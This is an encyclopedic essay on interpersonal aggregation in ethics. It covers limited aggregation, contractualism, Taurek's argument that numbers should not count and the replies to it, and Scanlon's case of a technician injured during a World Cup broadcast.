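# Can many small losses outweigh a few large gains? Limited aggregation, contractualism and risk

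## What does it mean to add up losses across people?

In moral philosophy, aggregation means adding up different people's gains or losses so that the total can determine what one ought to do. Utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, puts no limit on aggregation. Many philosophers think this is a mistake, and since the 1970s they have argued over where the mistake lies. Some hold that losses to different people never add up, while others hold that they add up only in certain cases. The dispute matters most when a choice sets a very large gain or loss for one person against a small one for each of a great many people.

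Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, describes two choices that illustrate the disagreement. Both face the manager of a public health system with a fixed budget. In the first, the manager can either save one young adult from dying of appendicitis, who will then live a full life in good health, or spare some number of people a mild headache lasting a day. In the second, the manager can either save the young adult or prevent some number of other young adults from becoming paraplegic. In either case, is there a number large enough that the manager should help the many and let the one die?

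A common view is that we should save a life rather than prevent any number of headaches, but should prevent a large enough number of paraplegias rather than save the life. In an online survey of 532 people that Voorhoeve reports, 63.9% took this view. Another 31.2% would save the life in both cases whatever the numbers, and 4.1% would help the larger group in both cases if it were large enough. Most respondents were philosophy students at the London School of Economics or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, and people already interested in the question were probably overrepresented. The survey is therefore weak evidence about the public, but it suggests that the mixed answer appeals to more than a handful of theorists.

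### Three ways of weighing claims

Philosophers usually describe such choices in terms of claims. A claim is a person's moral case for being helped or spared. In *How to Count Sore Throats*, Bourguignon and Mossé say that a person has a claim against a burden if and only if they have an interest in not bearing it, so a claim need not be a right. A claim is stronger the more the person stands to gain or lose, and the worse off they would otherwise be.

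Full aggregation is the view that enough small claims can outweigh any large claim. Suppose that a day's headache is a millionth as bad as an early death. If we add up the harms, more than a million such headaches outweigh one death. In general, a small harm of size *s* outweighs a large harm of size *L* once more than *L/s* people suffer it, and that number is finite as long as *s* is greater than zero.

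Giving extra weight to people who are badly off, as prioritarians do, only changes how many small losses it takes to outweigh a large one. If the death counts ten times as much, it takes ten million headaches to balance it instead of one million. For this reason, Voorhoeve groups the standard versions of prioritarianism with utilitarianism on both choices. To avoid the conclusion that enough headaches outweigh a death, one has to deny either that a headache keeps its small positive weight whatever else is at stake, or that the weights of different people's headaches add up.

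Someone who denies that losses add up across people can use pairwise comparison, which sets claims against each other one person at a time and lets the strongest single claim win. The young adult's claim beats that of any one headache sufferer, so it wins however many sufferers there are. But death is also worse than paraplegia, so the young adult also wins against a thousand or a million people facing paralysis, which most people find hard to accept. And where the claims are equal, as with one life against five, the method on its face produces only a tie, a result the philosopher John Taurek accepted.

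Limited aggregation, also called partial aggregation, allows smaller claims to add up against a larger one only if they are close enough to it in strength. A claim that is close enough is called relevant. Paraplegia is relevant to death, so enough cases of it can outweigh a death. Headaches are not relevant to death, so they are excluded from the sum rather than given a very low weight, which is why no number of them can outweigh a death. Defenders of the view disagree about how close a claim must be, and to which claim.

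| View | One death or many headaches | One death or many paraplegias |
|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Spare the headaches, if there are enough | Prevent the paraplegias, if there are enough |
| Pairwise comparison | Save the life | Save the life |
| Limited aggregation | Save the life | Prevent the paraplegias, if there are enough |

In *On Limited Aggregation*, Tomlin (2017) points out that the mixed answer looks inconsistent at first sight. Its defenders have to explain why numbers count against a death in one case but not in the other.

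### Nobody suffers the sum

The main motive for resisting full aggregation is called the separateness of persons. Adding up gains and losses within a single life seems plainly right. A visit to the dentist hurts, but the same person later enjoys healthier teeth, which makes up for the pain. Utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society. John Rawls complained in 1971 that their theory "does not take seriously the distinction between persons", and Robert Nozick added in 1974 that someone sacrificed for others "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice". *Separateness of Persons*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism co-written by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, quotes both and tries to answer them.

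In the headache case, the complaint is that if the young adult dies so that a million and one people can avoid a headache, nobody receives a benefit nearly as large as the young adult's loss. Stand to Reason's *No One Suffers More Than One Person's Pain* quotes C. S. Lewis making a similar point about toothache. If two people in a room each have a toothache of intensity *x*, one may say that the room contains 2*x* of pain, but nobody in it feels 2*x*.

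The fact that nobody suffers the combined loss doesn't by itself show that losses can't be added up across people. In *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics*, Patrick Wu calls this a poor argument, even though he rejects aggregation. It assumes that a sum of moral importance exists only if somebody undergoes everything in the sum, and anyone who believes in adding up will reject that premise. A lift's cable, for example, has to hold the passengers' combined weight, even though no single passenger weighs that much.

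Wu prefers to ask what kind of quantity moral importance is. Some quantities, such as weight, add up across people, but sprinting ability does not. If one person runs the hundred metres in twenty seconds, another in nineteen and Usain Bolt in nine, there is no sensible answer to how many ordinary runners equal Bolt. Curiosity and surprise also seem not to add up, and they depend on a person's point of view, as does the moral importance of what happens to that person. The analogy gives only some reason to doubt that moral importance adds up across people. A thousand deaths do seem much worse than one, as Wu admits, whereas a thousand slow runners do not seem any faster than one.

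Defenders of aggregation think that valuing people separately is a reason to add up their losses, not an objection to doing so. Chappell (2025) argues in *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons* that valuing people separately means having a distinct desire for each person's well-being, and that these desires add up. Someone who wants each of five strangers to live gets more of what they want if all five live than if only one does. Chappell contrasts this with someone whose only wish is that the worst-off position be less bad, and who therefore stops caring about one person's suffering after finding someone worse off. This is a good argument against caring only about the worst off, but it has less force against someone who cares about every headache and every death, and who denies only that the headaches together can justify leaving a person to die.

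The separateness of persons is also a problem for limited aggregation, because nobody suffers the sum of a thousand paraplegias either. Taken strictly, it supports comparing claims one to one, so a defender of limited aggregation needs a second idea. Voorhoeve openly adds that each person's well-being has equal value, which is a reason to treat satisfying a thousand equal claims as a thousand times as important as satisfying one. Limited aggregation is his compromise between the two ideas. It lets totals decide, provided that the result does not stray too far from satisfying the strongest claim.

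### Contractualism

Contractualism, the theory T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), bases a test of right and wrong on the separateness of persons. An act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, if a principle burdens Ann, and every alternative burdens Ben more heavily, then Ann cannot reasonably reject it. People may object only on their own behalf, so a million headache sufferers have a million slight objections but no joint one. The original theory therefore leads to pairwise comparison, and it accounts easily for Scanlon's best-known example, in which a television station should rescue a technician from agony even though millions will miss part of a match. Objections can also concern things other than well-being. A person can reject a principle that assigns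 burdens by race because it is disrespectful, even if a random draw would impose burdens just as heavy. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) regrets the theory's name, which suggests an agreement that nobody has made, and now also regards his earlier ban on aggregation as a mistake. He still holds that only an individual's personal reasons can be grounds for rejecting a principle.

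### Better outcomes, duties and harm

One can accept that full aggregation ranks outcomes correctly and still refuse to let the young adult die. Perhaps a million and one headaches are a worse outcome than one death, but concluding that one ought therefore to prevent the headaches takes a further step. *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (Zhang, 2024) identifies this as the step that theories like Scanlon's block. On such theories, whether an act is permissible depends on what it means for single individuals, and none of them suffers the total.

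Limited aggregation likewise comes in two forms. Scanlon, Frances Kamm and Voorhoeve apply it to whom one should save, while Larry Temkin applies it to how bad outcomes are. Temkin holds that virtually any number of short, mild headaches would be less bad than fifty people suffering a condition such as quadriplegia. As Tomlin observes, someone who agrees with Temkin can also hold that one must always bring about the best outcome, so limited aggregation is compatible with consequentialism.

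Separating outcomes from duties does not remove every difficulty. Wu imagines a stagehand who collapses just before an opera begins, and an audience of a googol people, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, who will have to wait a few minutes if anyone helps. Wu asks how much the delay matters by itself. If it matters enormously, our intuitions about it are badly wrong, and it is unclear why we should trust them when they favour the stagehand. If it matters little, then these small losses fail to add up even when there is no larger loss to weigh against them, which suggests that losses never add up. Wu concludes that there is no stable middle position. A defender of limited aggregation can reply that the delay is a very bad outcome, but that the intuition about the stagehand concerns what people may ask of one another. This reply is consistent, but it accepts that intuition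 while rejecting the closely related one that the delay matters little.

The two opening choices concern whom to help when one cannot help everybody, and harming people raises a separate question. Someone who would let the young adult die to spare enough people a headache need not think it permissible to kill a young adult for the same purpose, as Tomlin notes. Full aggregation about rescue is compatible with strong rights against being killed. In a medical example of Scanlon's, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, permissibility also depends on how people are saved, not only on how many. Doctors with a scarce drug may give it to five patients who need it, although a sixth will die without it. They may not withhold the drug from the sixth patient in order to transplant his organs into five others, even though one person dies and five live in both cases.

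### Large gains as large claims

In the examples so far, the person with the most at stake has faced death or great pain. A person who stands to miss a large benefit can also have a great deal at stake. The strength of a claim depends on how much better off the person would be with help, so someone who would miss a very large gain has, other things equal, a very strong claim.

Derek Parfit gives an example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a woman called Blue and some other people will die at 30 if we do nothing. We can let Blue live to 70 while the others still die at 30, or let everyone, including Blue, live to 35. Blue has 35 years at stake and each of the others has five, so pairwise comparison favours Blue, even against a million others. Adding up the years favours the others once there are at least eight of them. Parfit thought it clearly false that we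 should give Blue the extra decades, and he urged contractualists to let people combine their objections.

The strength of a person's claim also depends on how well off they already are. Scanlon is inclined to agree with Parfit that the reason to give someone more years of life, or relief from pain, can vary with how badly off the person will be without it. On this view, a comfortable person has a weaker claim to a large gain than a poor person has to the same gain. Voorhoeve gives absolute priority neither to the size of the gain nor to how badly off the person is, so a large gain to someone moderately well off can outrank a small gain to someone badly off.

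The textbook chapter *Separateness of Persons* gives the extreme example of taking a dollar from each of a billion poor people and giving the billion dollars to someone already wealthy. The wealthy person gains a billion times as much money as any one person loses, but the difference in well-being is much smaller, because extra money matters less to people who have plenty. The wealthy person's claim is weaker still because they are already well off. It may still be the strongest single claim, since losing one dollar is a slight loss even for most poor people. If it is, pairwise comparison favours the transfer, and so does limited aggregation if a lost dollar is too small to be relevant. The refusal to add losses, which protected the young adult when many people's headaches were on the other side, would then benefit the rich at the expense of the poor. An opponent of aggregation can answer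 that the transfer takes money from people who own it, and that this is wrong whatever the recipient would gain. That answer doesn't apply if the money is public and the choice is between giving one person a billion dollars and giving a billion people a dollar each.

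## Should the number of people count at all?

Most people who reject full aggregation still think that we should save five strangers rather than one when all six face death, although pairwise comparison yields only a tie. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, accepted the tie and argued that the number of people on each side is never in itself a reason to help that side. Hardly anyone agrees with him, but Otsuka (2006) admits in *Saving lives, moral theory, and the claims of individuals* that the ordinary view is "surprisingly difficult" to support in theory. Many of the arguments for it are circular.

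### David and the five

Taurek borrows his main case from Philippa Foot. You own a supply of a life-saving drug, and six people will die without it. One of them, David, needs all of it, while each of the other five needs only a fifth. You have not promised the drug to anyone. Most people say that, other things being equal, you must save the five, because five deaths are worse than one.

Now suppose that David is your friend and the five are strangers. Many people think that you may give him the drug, and Taurek agrees, but he finds this hard to reconcile with a duty to save the five. Your friendship doesn't make David's death a worse event. Nor does it oblige you to save him, since people think only that you may. So if you had a duty to save the five, merely preferring David would release you from it, and real duties are not that easy to escape. If the five had contracted with you in advance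 for the drug, or if they were soldiers and you were the army doctor in charge of the last doses, your friendship with David would not excuse you from giving it to them. Taurek concludes that either you may not save your friend or nobody had a duty to save the five in the first place.

To support the second answer, Taurek imagines that David owns the drug. If you told David that five deaths are worse than one, he could fairly ask, "Worse for whom?" David's death is worse for him, although the other deaths are worse for the five. None of the five has a claim on his drug, and if they took it by force they would be murderers. Taurek thinks it is obvious that David may save himself.

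Taurek then uses a general principle to move from David's choice to a stranger's. Suppose a third party can spare either B or C a loss. Special obligations aside, he argues, the third party has a duty to spare C only when B would have had that duty if the choice had been B's. David would have no duty to give his drug to the five, so a stranger who owned it would have no duty to give it to them.

The principle applies well beyond cases of equal loss. Most people think that you may keep your own arm rather than save a stranger's life. It follows that a bystander who can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm, without losing anything himself, does nothing wrong by saving the arm. Taurek accepts this. He allows that he would help the person with more to lose if the difference were large enough, but he thinks that in such cases the other person ought to accept the smaller loss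 too.

### Losses to people and the loss of people

Taurek also denies that the deaths of the five would be simply worse than David's. If one outcome is worse, and not just worse for somebody, then everyone ought to prefer the other. But David prefers to live, and Taurek sees no moral failing in that.

If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, Taurek would save five of them rather than one, because five are worth five times as much to him. But with people, he considers what each person stands to lose from their own point of view, and nobody's loss grows because four others die as well. He says the same of pain, and thinks it would be contemptible for a crowd to ask one person to suffer severe pain so that each of its members could avoid a lesser pain.

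With no reason to prefer either side, Taurek would flip a coin, which gives each of the six an even chance of surviving. He would do the same if fifty people were on the other side.

Taurek recognizes that flipping a coin seems wrong when the person choosing is a Coast Guard captain, midway between a large group at the north end of an erupting island and a few people in the south. He grants that the captain may have a duty to sail north, but he traces it to an agreement among the people whose ship it is. If none of them knows where they will be when the volcano erupts, a policy of rescuing the larger group gives each of them the best chance, so all can accept it. This explanation fails if most of the islanders live in the north and everybody knows it, since the southerners would then be paying for a ship that always rescues others first. It also doesn't apply to a passer-by who owns a boat.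 Taurek can therefore endorse counting numbers in some public services, but only where the people at risk could have agreed to it beforehand.

Many readers take Taurek to hold that a rescuer must give everyone an equal chance. Lang and Lawlor (2016), in *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism*, argue that his position is weaker. The text supports their reading, because Taurek says what he would do and never says that others must do the same. If there were a duty to flip coins, it would also be wrong for the friend to simply hand David the drug. Lang and Lawlor add that Taurek's reasons for caring about equal chances should have made him more open to counting numbers, and they favour a pluralism that gives weight to both. His critics therefore need to refute only the claim that it is permissible to save the one.

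### Parfit's reply

In *Innumerate Ethics* (1978), Derek Parfit argues against the step from what David may do to what a stranger may do. David may save himself because the life at stake is his own, so his permission is agent-relative, meaning that it depends on who is acting. It does not pass to a stranger with the drug, who would lose nothing by giving it to the five. Parfit could think of nobody besides Taurek who believed both that we may favour ourselves and that any such permission must extend to everyone. He thinks most of us would reject Taurek's principle rather than give up the conviction that a bystander should save a life before a stranger's arm.

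He treats the argument from friendship in the same way. If David is only someone you would rather save, we should give up the idea that you may save him. If he is someone you love, his death would be a great loss to you, and a real duty to strangers can give way to such a loss. Taurek's examples of contracts and army doctors don't show otherwise, because a special obligation may require sacrifices that an ordinary rescuer need not make. David is also not morally deficient for preferring the worse of two outcomes when the better one would kill him.

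These replies seem to me to dispose of the arguments that start from David's own permission and from friendship.

That leaves Taurek's refusal to add together the suffering of different people. Parfit points out that fifty headaches in one person's life may involve more suffering than a single migraine, and that Taurek has no objection to this sum. If fifty people have one such headache each, there is about as much suffering as before. Taurek can accept this and still deny that the total matters morally, so Parfit also asks what could support that denial. Some people would prevent one person's agony rather than any number of minor pains, and they might conclude that pains in different lives don't add up morally. But they may only be giving priority to whoever is worst off.

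Parfit separates the two explanations with an example. Yesterday many people were in agony while one other person, Z, was in minor pain. Today we can spare either Z a day of agony or each of the many a day of minor pain. If we help the many, Z will have had one day of agony and one of minor pain. If we help Z, each of the many will have had the same. Priority for the worst off therefore gives us no reason to favour Z. Someone who would still help Z, whatever the numbers, can say that the urgency of a claim doesn't always match the badness of an outcome. They can refuse to add up minor pains against agony but still count numbers when the harms are equal, so they aren't committed to flipping a coin between saving one life and saving a million.

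In 1988, John Sanders replied to Taurek that we should consider the loss *of* persons as well as losses *to* persons, because persons are valuable in themselves. Cohen, in *Don't Count on Taurek*, observes that this appeals to a kind of badness that isn't bad for anybody, which is what Taurek rejects. Sanders explains the ordinary view to people who already hold it but gives Taurek no new reason to adopt it.

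### Breaking the tie

In the 1990s Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon tried to show, without adding anything up, that the number of people counts. Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, works through their argument using a case in which Alan needs all of a medicine and Bob and Christine each need half.

If only Alan is in danger, you must save him. If Alan and Bob are in danger and you can save only one, Bob's claim balances Alan's and you may save either. Now suppose you can save either Alan or both Bob and Christine. If you may still choose either side, you are deciding as if Christine weren't there, and she can complain that her life has been given less significance than the others'. Her claim must therefore break the tie, so you must save Bob and Christine. The complaint is Christine's alone, so the argument appears to respect Scanlon's rule that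 only individuals can object to a principle.

Otsuka objects in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one* (2000) that the tie-breaker brings in combined claims after all. If we compare the three people one to one, Bob's claim ties with Alan's, and so does Christine's. Christine's claim tips the balance only because Bob's is already on her side, so Alan loses to the two claims combined. This was a serious problem for Scanlon as long as he banned aggregation, but he had dropped the ban by 2025.

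A defender might reply that Bob's and Alan's claims cancel each other out, so Christine's claim alone decides the matter. In *Aggregation and two moral methods* (2005), Kamm responds to Otsuka by distinguishing conceptions of pairwise comparison. Doggett finds cancelling very odd. There is still a reason to save Bob after Christine arrives, and it is hard to see how her needing help could remove it. If that reason remains and joins the reason to save Christine, the two are being added.

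Doggett also argues that Christine does make a difference on Taurek's view. Her arrival means that you may save her, and that you must do so if you save Bob. Alan and Bob each make the same kind of difference. If a fourth person, Diane, joins Bob and Christine, people who think the numbers count will still save the same side, and nobody thinks that they have slighted Diane. The cases differ in that Diane joins the side that already has more people, while Christine joins one of two equal sides. But Kamm and Scanlon need an argument that a newcomer to a tie must break it, because that is the conclusion in dispute.

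Adding the reasons together creates a further difficulty. Suppose that you can save either Fred or George from death, and that saving George would leave enough medicine to save Helga's finger. If Helga's reason is added to George's, you must let Fred die. Kamm and Doggett both think that you may save Fred. Kamm argues that it would be disrespectful to deprive Fred of his chance of living for so small a gain, and Bourguignon and Mossé say something similar about letting a sore throat break a tie between two lives. Doggett, who ends up siding with Taurek, replies that appealing to respect doesn't settle how large the extra loss has to be to matter, a question that defenders of limited aggregation must answer whenever harms are unequal.

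### Weighted lotteries

In a weighted lottery, numbers affect people's chances but don't settle the outcome. In the version Jens Timmermann defended in 2004, each of the six people in Taurek's case has one ticket. If David's ticket comes up, he gets the drug. If one of the other five tickets comes up, its holder gets a fifth of the drug and the other four get the rest, which is enough to save them all. David has one chance in six of surviving, and each of the five has five in six.

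| Procedure | David's chance | Chance for each of the five | Average number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Weighted lottery | 1/6 | 5/6 | 4⅓ |
| Save the five | 0 | 1 | 5 |

This answers Christine's complaint, because her arrival cuts Alan's chance from a half to a third. With a million people on the other side, David's chance would be slightly less than one in a million, so the larger group would almost always win.

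Scanlon accepts that the lottery gives every person some weight but thinks it is the wrong kind. In a passage that Doggett quotes, he argues that once we have fully taken into account the importance of saving the one, there is no reason "to reshuffle the moral deck". The need of a second person on the other side is a reason to save that person, not a reason to improve their odds. This will persuade only those who already think that the comparison favours one side. Parfit's doubt about coin flips applies more widely. It is David's bad luck that his survival conflicts with that of five others, and making more depend on luck doesn't get rid of bad luck. It may also do more harm, since in one case out of six the lottery leaves five people dead where one would have died.

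Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, denies that we have to choose between numbers and equal chances. According to Cohen, he defends Sanders's suggestion that a coin flip may be right for one against five but not when the difference in numbers is huge. This avoids the least believable part of Taurek's view, but it requires a point at which the difference becomes too large for a coin flip, and any such point will look arbitrary to someone.

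More recently, Sušnik (2026), in *Counting Years of Life*, suggests that we can keep the spirit of Taurek's argument and avoid its counterintuitive results by considering how many years a person is expected to live. If we may add the years of different people, five people with forty years each ahead of them outweigh David with his forty, but Taurek refused to make this kind of sum. If we compare years only one person at a time, the proposal can favour a young person over an old one, but it can't help us choose between David and the five when they are all the same age.

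### Three pills for four patients

Otsuka makes a different argument in *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*. He claims that refusing to count numbers leads to inconsistent choices. He is arguing against supporters of pairwise comparison, who think we ought to give the larger of two benefits when other things are equal.

A disease has paralysed all four limbs of four patients, and you have three pills. For each of the first three patients, one pill restores both arms and further pills do nothing. The fourth patient regains one limb with each pill.

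| Option | First three patients | Fourth patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three regain both arms | Regains nothing |
| 2 | Two regain both arms | Regains one arm |
| 3 | One regains both arms | Regains both arms |
| 4 | None regains anything | Regains both arms and a leg |

Option 1 is better than option 2, because the third pill restores two limbs to one patient instead of one limb to another. For the same reason, option 2 is better than option 3, and option 3 is better than option 4. But option 4 is also better than option 1, because it gives the fourth patient three limbs, while no one else can gain more than two, and someone who refuses to add must give three people's gains of two limbs each no more weight than one person's. Every option is therefore worse than some other option. Counting numbers breaks the circle, since three patients with working arms can then outweigh one patient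 with three working limbs.

Kirsten Meyer replied in 2006 that we should reject the rule about larger benefits. On her account, as Cohen reports it, a person who starts out worse off has a stronger claim. When two people are equally badly off and both would gain something serious, neither has the stronger claim, even if one would gain more. The four patients start out equally paralysed and every pill does serious good, so none of the four options is better than another, and you should give each patient a chance of treatment.

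Cohen replies with a case in which two people are falling into volcanoes and you can rescue only one. Both would suffer terribly, but one would suffer far more because of his physiology. It seems clear that you should rescue him, although both harms are serious and both people were equally well off before they fell. Cohen then rebuilds the circle of preferences using harms that differ this much. Four people each face 10 units of suffering. One pill reduces the suffering of any of the first three to 1 unit. For the fourth person, successive pills reduce it to 5 units, then 1, then none. The preferences form the same circle as before, and Meyer's principle cannot break it unless she rejects the verdict in the volcano case.

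The repaired argument applies to fewer views than Otsuka's. Cohen shows that it doesn't work against supporters of weighted lotteries, who can hold a draw among the four instead of preferring option 4 to option 1. He thinks that it does work against Taurek, and that it uses no premise Taurek rejects. This last claim is doubtful. Taurek says that a bystander may save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die, and he expressly declines to argue that we must spare whoever faces the greater pain. Without a duty to provide the larger benefit, option 1 need not be better than option 2, so the circle doesn't arise. To stay consistent, Taurek has to accept that the bystander may save the arm. The argument is a much stronger objection to people who share his refusal to add but think that the bystander must save the life.

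People who count numbers can also end up with circular preferences of this kind. Otsuka describes a row of 26 buttons, where each button spares twice as many people as the one before, but from a slightly milder pain. According to common sense, each button is better than the one before it, yet the first, which spares one person an afternoon of excruciating pain, is better than the last, which spares about 34 million people an afternoon of very mild pain. Otsuka suspects that small differences mislead us here, but he doesn't claim to have shown it.

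### Equality on both sides

Parfit ended his reply to Taurek with a slogan: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Taurek thought that equal concern for each person was instead a reason not to count the numbers. Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, argues that equality doesn't settle which of them is right.

He compares rescues with elections. Under majority rule, the option with more votes wins. Under unanimity rule, an option beats another only if every voter prefers it, so any one person can block a result. Both rules treat voters equally because it makes no difference who casts which vote. Counting numbers is like majority rule, and Taurek's view is like unanimity rule, since one person's interests are enough to prevent a duty to save the many. Both views therefore count people equally but disagree about how each person should count.

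Proofs that numbers matter need a further premise. Kamm and Scanlon's argument, for example, assumes that one more person on either side must break a tie. This is true under majority rule but not under a rule requiring a two-thirds majority. If two people vote for one option and three for another, neither option wins, even if one of the three changes sides. Few would say that such a rule treats the voters as unequals.

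Another of Kamm's arguments relies on the idea that different people's lives are interchangeable in value. Saving Bob and Christine is better than saving Bob alone, because it is better for Christine and worse for nobody. Saving Bob alone is exactly as good as saving Alan alone. So saving Bob and Christine is better than saving Alan. Muñoz finds a forerunner of this argument in Kavka (1979), *The Numbers Should Count*, which relies on the principle that if two things are each exactly as good as a third, they are exactly as good as each other. If saving Alan were exactly as good as saving Bob, and exactly as good as saving Bob and Christine, then saving Bob and Christine would be no better than saving Bob alone, which even Taurek can't believe.

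Muñoz answers on Taurek's behalf that saving Alan and saving Bob are "on a par" rather than exactly equal in value. Neither is better, but they are good in different ways, because one is good for Alan and the other for Bob. When two options are on a par, something can be better than one of them without being better than the other. Saving Bob and Christine can therefore be better than saving Bob alone but no better than saving Alan.

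Nien-hê Hsieh, Alan Strudler and David Wasserman argue more directly from equality. An officer can send armour to one soldier at one outpost or to five at another, and everyone left without it will die. They say the officer should come as close as possible to equipping all six, which means helping the five. But if we measure inequality by adding up the differences between each pair of soldiers, we get five differences whichever outpost receives the armour, and none if neither does. Muñoz argues that their conclusion is supported instead by a duty to spread a scarce good widely, which a utilitarian rejects without regarding anybody as less than equal.

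None of this makes Taurek right, and Muñoz himself calls the view "extreme, bordering on incredible". He conjectures that no argument from neutral premises will settle whether numbers count. But the appeal to parity may give Taurek less than he needs. It explains well why saving Helga's finger doesn't oblige you to save George rather than Fred, because a small addition to one of two options that are on a par need not make it better than the other. But a large addition can make it better. Muñoz agrees that saving one person's arm is on a par with saving another's, and that saving a third person's life is better than either. To defend a coin flip between one life and a million, Taurek has to say that 999,999 further lives are still not a large enough addition.

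## Why rescue one technician while millions watch the match?

Refusing to add up losses leads to an answer that few people accept when everyone stands to lose the same thing, as David and the five do. But adding them up can look just as bad when the losses are very unequal, as in Scanlon's best-known case. *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram 2006) quotes the case in full from *What We Owe to Each Other*.

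Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Electrical equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. To free him, we would have to switch off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match that a great many people are watching. The match has another hour to run, and Jones's injury won't get worse in that time. Should we free him now or wait for the match to end?

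Scanlon thinks we should free the technician now, however many people are watching. Full aggregation implies that we should wait until the match ends if the audience is large enough, and World Cup matches draw very large audiences.

In 1998 Scanlon explained his answer by comparing individual objections. Jones can object to any principle that lets the station wait, because it would leave him in agony for an hour. A viewer can object to a principle that requires the station to free Jones, because it would interrupt the match. Jones's objection is much stronger, so a reasonable viewer withdraws theirs. The same is true of every other viewer, and because the objections are compared one at a time, Jones never faces one larger than a single viewer's.

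This reasoning depends on what Parfit called the individualist restriction, under which people may reject a principle only for personal reasons, such as its effects on their own well-being or status. As Zhang explains, this means a viewer can't cite the whole audience's disappointment as part of their own complaint, because they don't suffer it. It also means the viewers can't combine their separate complaints into one.

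### How much the case proves

Bertram could imagine some members of Harvard's philosophy department switching off the transmitter at once, but he thought the example fails as an appeal to common convictions. That is one philosopher's impression, and most of the comments below his post are jokes. A few commenters, though, point out features of the case that could make us want to rescue Jones even if there is nothing wrong with adding up the viewers' losses.

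One reader points out that we would be saving Jones from a harm, while the viewers would only miss a benefit, so someone who thinks preventing harms matters more than providing benefits might rescue him. The same reader concedes that this can't be the whole explanation, since few people think that preventing a harm always comes first, but suspects that our intuitions about very large numbers are poor anyway. Another reader doubts that anybody could know that the injury won't get worse, because the shocks might set off a heart condition. A third remarks that half-time usually lasts about fifteen minutes. A match with an hour still to run has just about reached half-time, so Jones could perhaps be rescued then.

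Scanlon can stipulate all of this away, but people don't always reason within his stipulations, so someone who says "free him now" may be worrying about what the shocks could do to Jones's heart.

Philosophers who work on aggregation mostly take the judgement for granted. Bourguignon and Mossé use the case as a standard example of small benefits that cannot together outweigh a large burden. However, Van Gils argues in *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism* that contractualists can either limit aggregation directly or adopt a "mixed solution" that doesn't limit it.

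Even if the intuition is sound, it may not count against consequentialism. A comment on the forum post *Moral categories and consequentialism* makes this point and recommends Parfit's treatment of the case. A consequentialist can hold, as Temkin might, that one person's hour of agony is a worse outcome than any number of interrupted matches, and free Jones to bring about the better outcome.

### A ban that goes too far

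If losses never add up across people, we should side with whoever has the strongest individual objection, even in cases where this seems wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example based on Parfit's work. Either one person will suffer agony for a hundred years, or a million people will each suffer it for a hundred years less a day. The one person's objection is slightly stronger than that of any individual among the million, so on this view we should let the million suffer.

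A contractualist might reply that the strength of a complaint needn't follow the amount of suffering so closely. Perhaps agony that lasts one day short of a century is as objectionable as a full century of it. The complaints would then be equal, and the extra people could break the tie. But a day of agony is just as terrible for somebody who has already suffered for almost a century.

Parfit also doubts that the restriction gives the right reason when it gives the right answer. Suppose that Blue, from his example about years of life, faces 100 days of pain and many other people face ten days each. We can spare Blue all her pain or spare the others theirs. Most people would help Blue, and pairwise comparison agrees. Now suppose that everyone, including Blue, faces 100 days, and we can either spare Blue all 100 or spare everyone ten. Pairwise comparison still favours Blue, who has 90 days at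 stake while each of the others has ten, but Parfit thinks it clearly false that we should help her alone. Blue still has the most to gain, but she is no longer worse off than the others. Parfit concludes that we should have helped her in the first case because she was worse off. Parfit (2003) had already objected, in *Justifiability to each person*, that the restriction can favour a large benefit to one person over more urgent benefits to many people who are worse off.

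Jones has more at stake than any viewer and is also much worse off. Someone who wants to free him could be responding to either fact, which is a serious problem for anyone who uses his case to defend the restriction.

Scanlon saw in 1998 that he needed a way to let numbers count. Besides the tie-breaking argument, he suggested that a lesser harm can be serious enough to be "relevant" to a greater one, and that we should then consider how many people face each. Zhang objects that Scanlon neither explained what makes a harm relevant nor showed that counting relevant harms is compatible with the individualist restriction. Combining the two ideas raises another problem. One more case of paraplegia can break a tie with a death only if several cases have together created the tie, and if they can do that, we need an explanation of why enough headaches can't.

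### Three people against four

In the paper he presented at New York University in October 2025, Scanlon says he had underestimated the problem with his ban on counting numbers. He used to think it merely gave the wrong answer in some cases. He now thinks it conflicts with contractualism itself, which requires us to justify principles by taking everyone's reasons into account. His mistake was to understand reasonable rejection in "a strictly bilateral way". On that reading, someone who wanted to reject a principle had to consider only the strongest single reason on the other side. A principle that lets a rescuer save one person instead of five therefore passed the test, although four people's reasons had played no part in it.

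Scanlon's solution begins with how one person's reasons add up. A father is deciding whether to stay at work and revise a paper. His wife would like his help with a project, and his daughter would like him to listen to her music practice. Together, these reasons can make it unreasonable for him to stay, even if neither would alone. This doesn't require any one person to suffer both losses.

Scanlon argues that the same kind of adding takes place when a person on one rock considers whether to reject a principle that permits the rescue of five people on another. Each of the five wants to live, and this gives the person a reason not to reject the principle. Together, the five reasons can make rejection unreasonable.

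To explain how they do so, Scanlon borrows from Frances Kamm and Rahul Kumar the idea that reasons of equal strength counterbalance one another. The single person's reason to want to be saved counterbalances the same reason held by one of the five, leaving four reasons against rejection. Kumar speaks of reasons "neutralizing" each other, but Scanlon and Kamm prefer to speak of balance, because a counterbalanced reason is still a reason. The method assumes that everyone's reasons are equally strong, which might not be true if the people on one rock were much younger.

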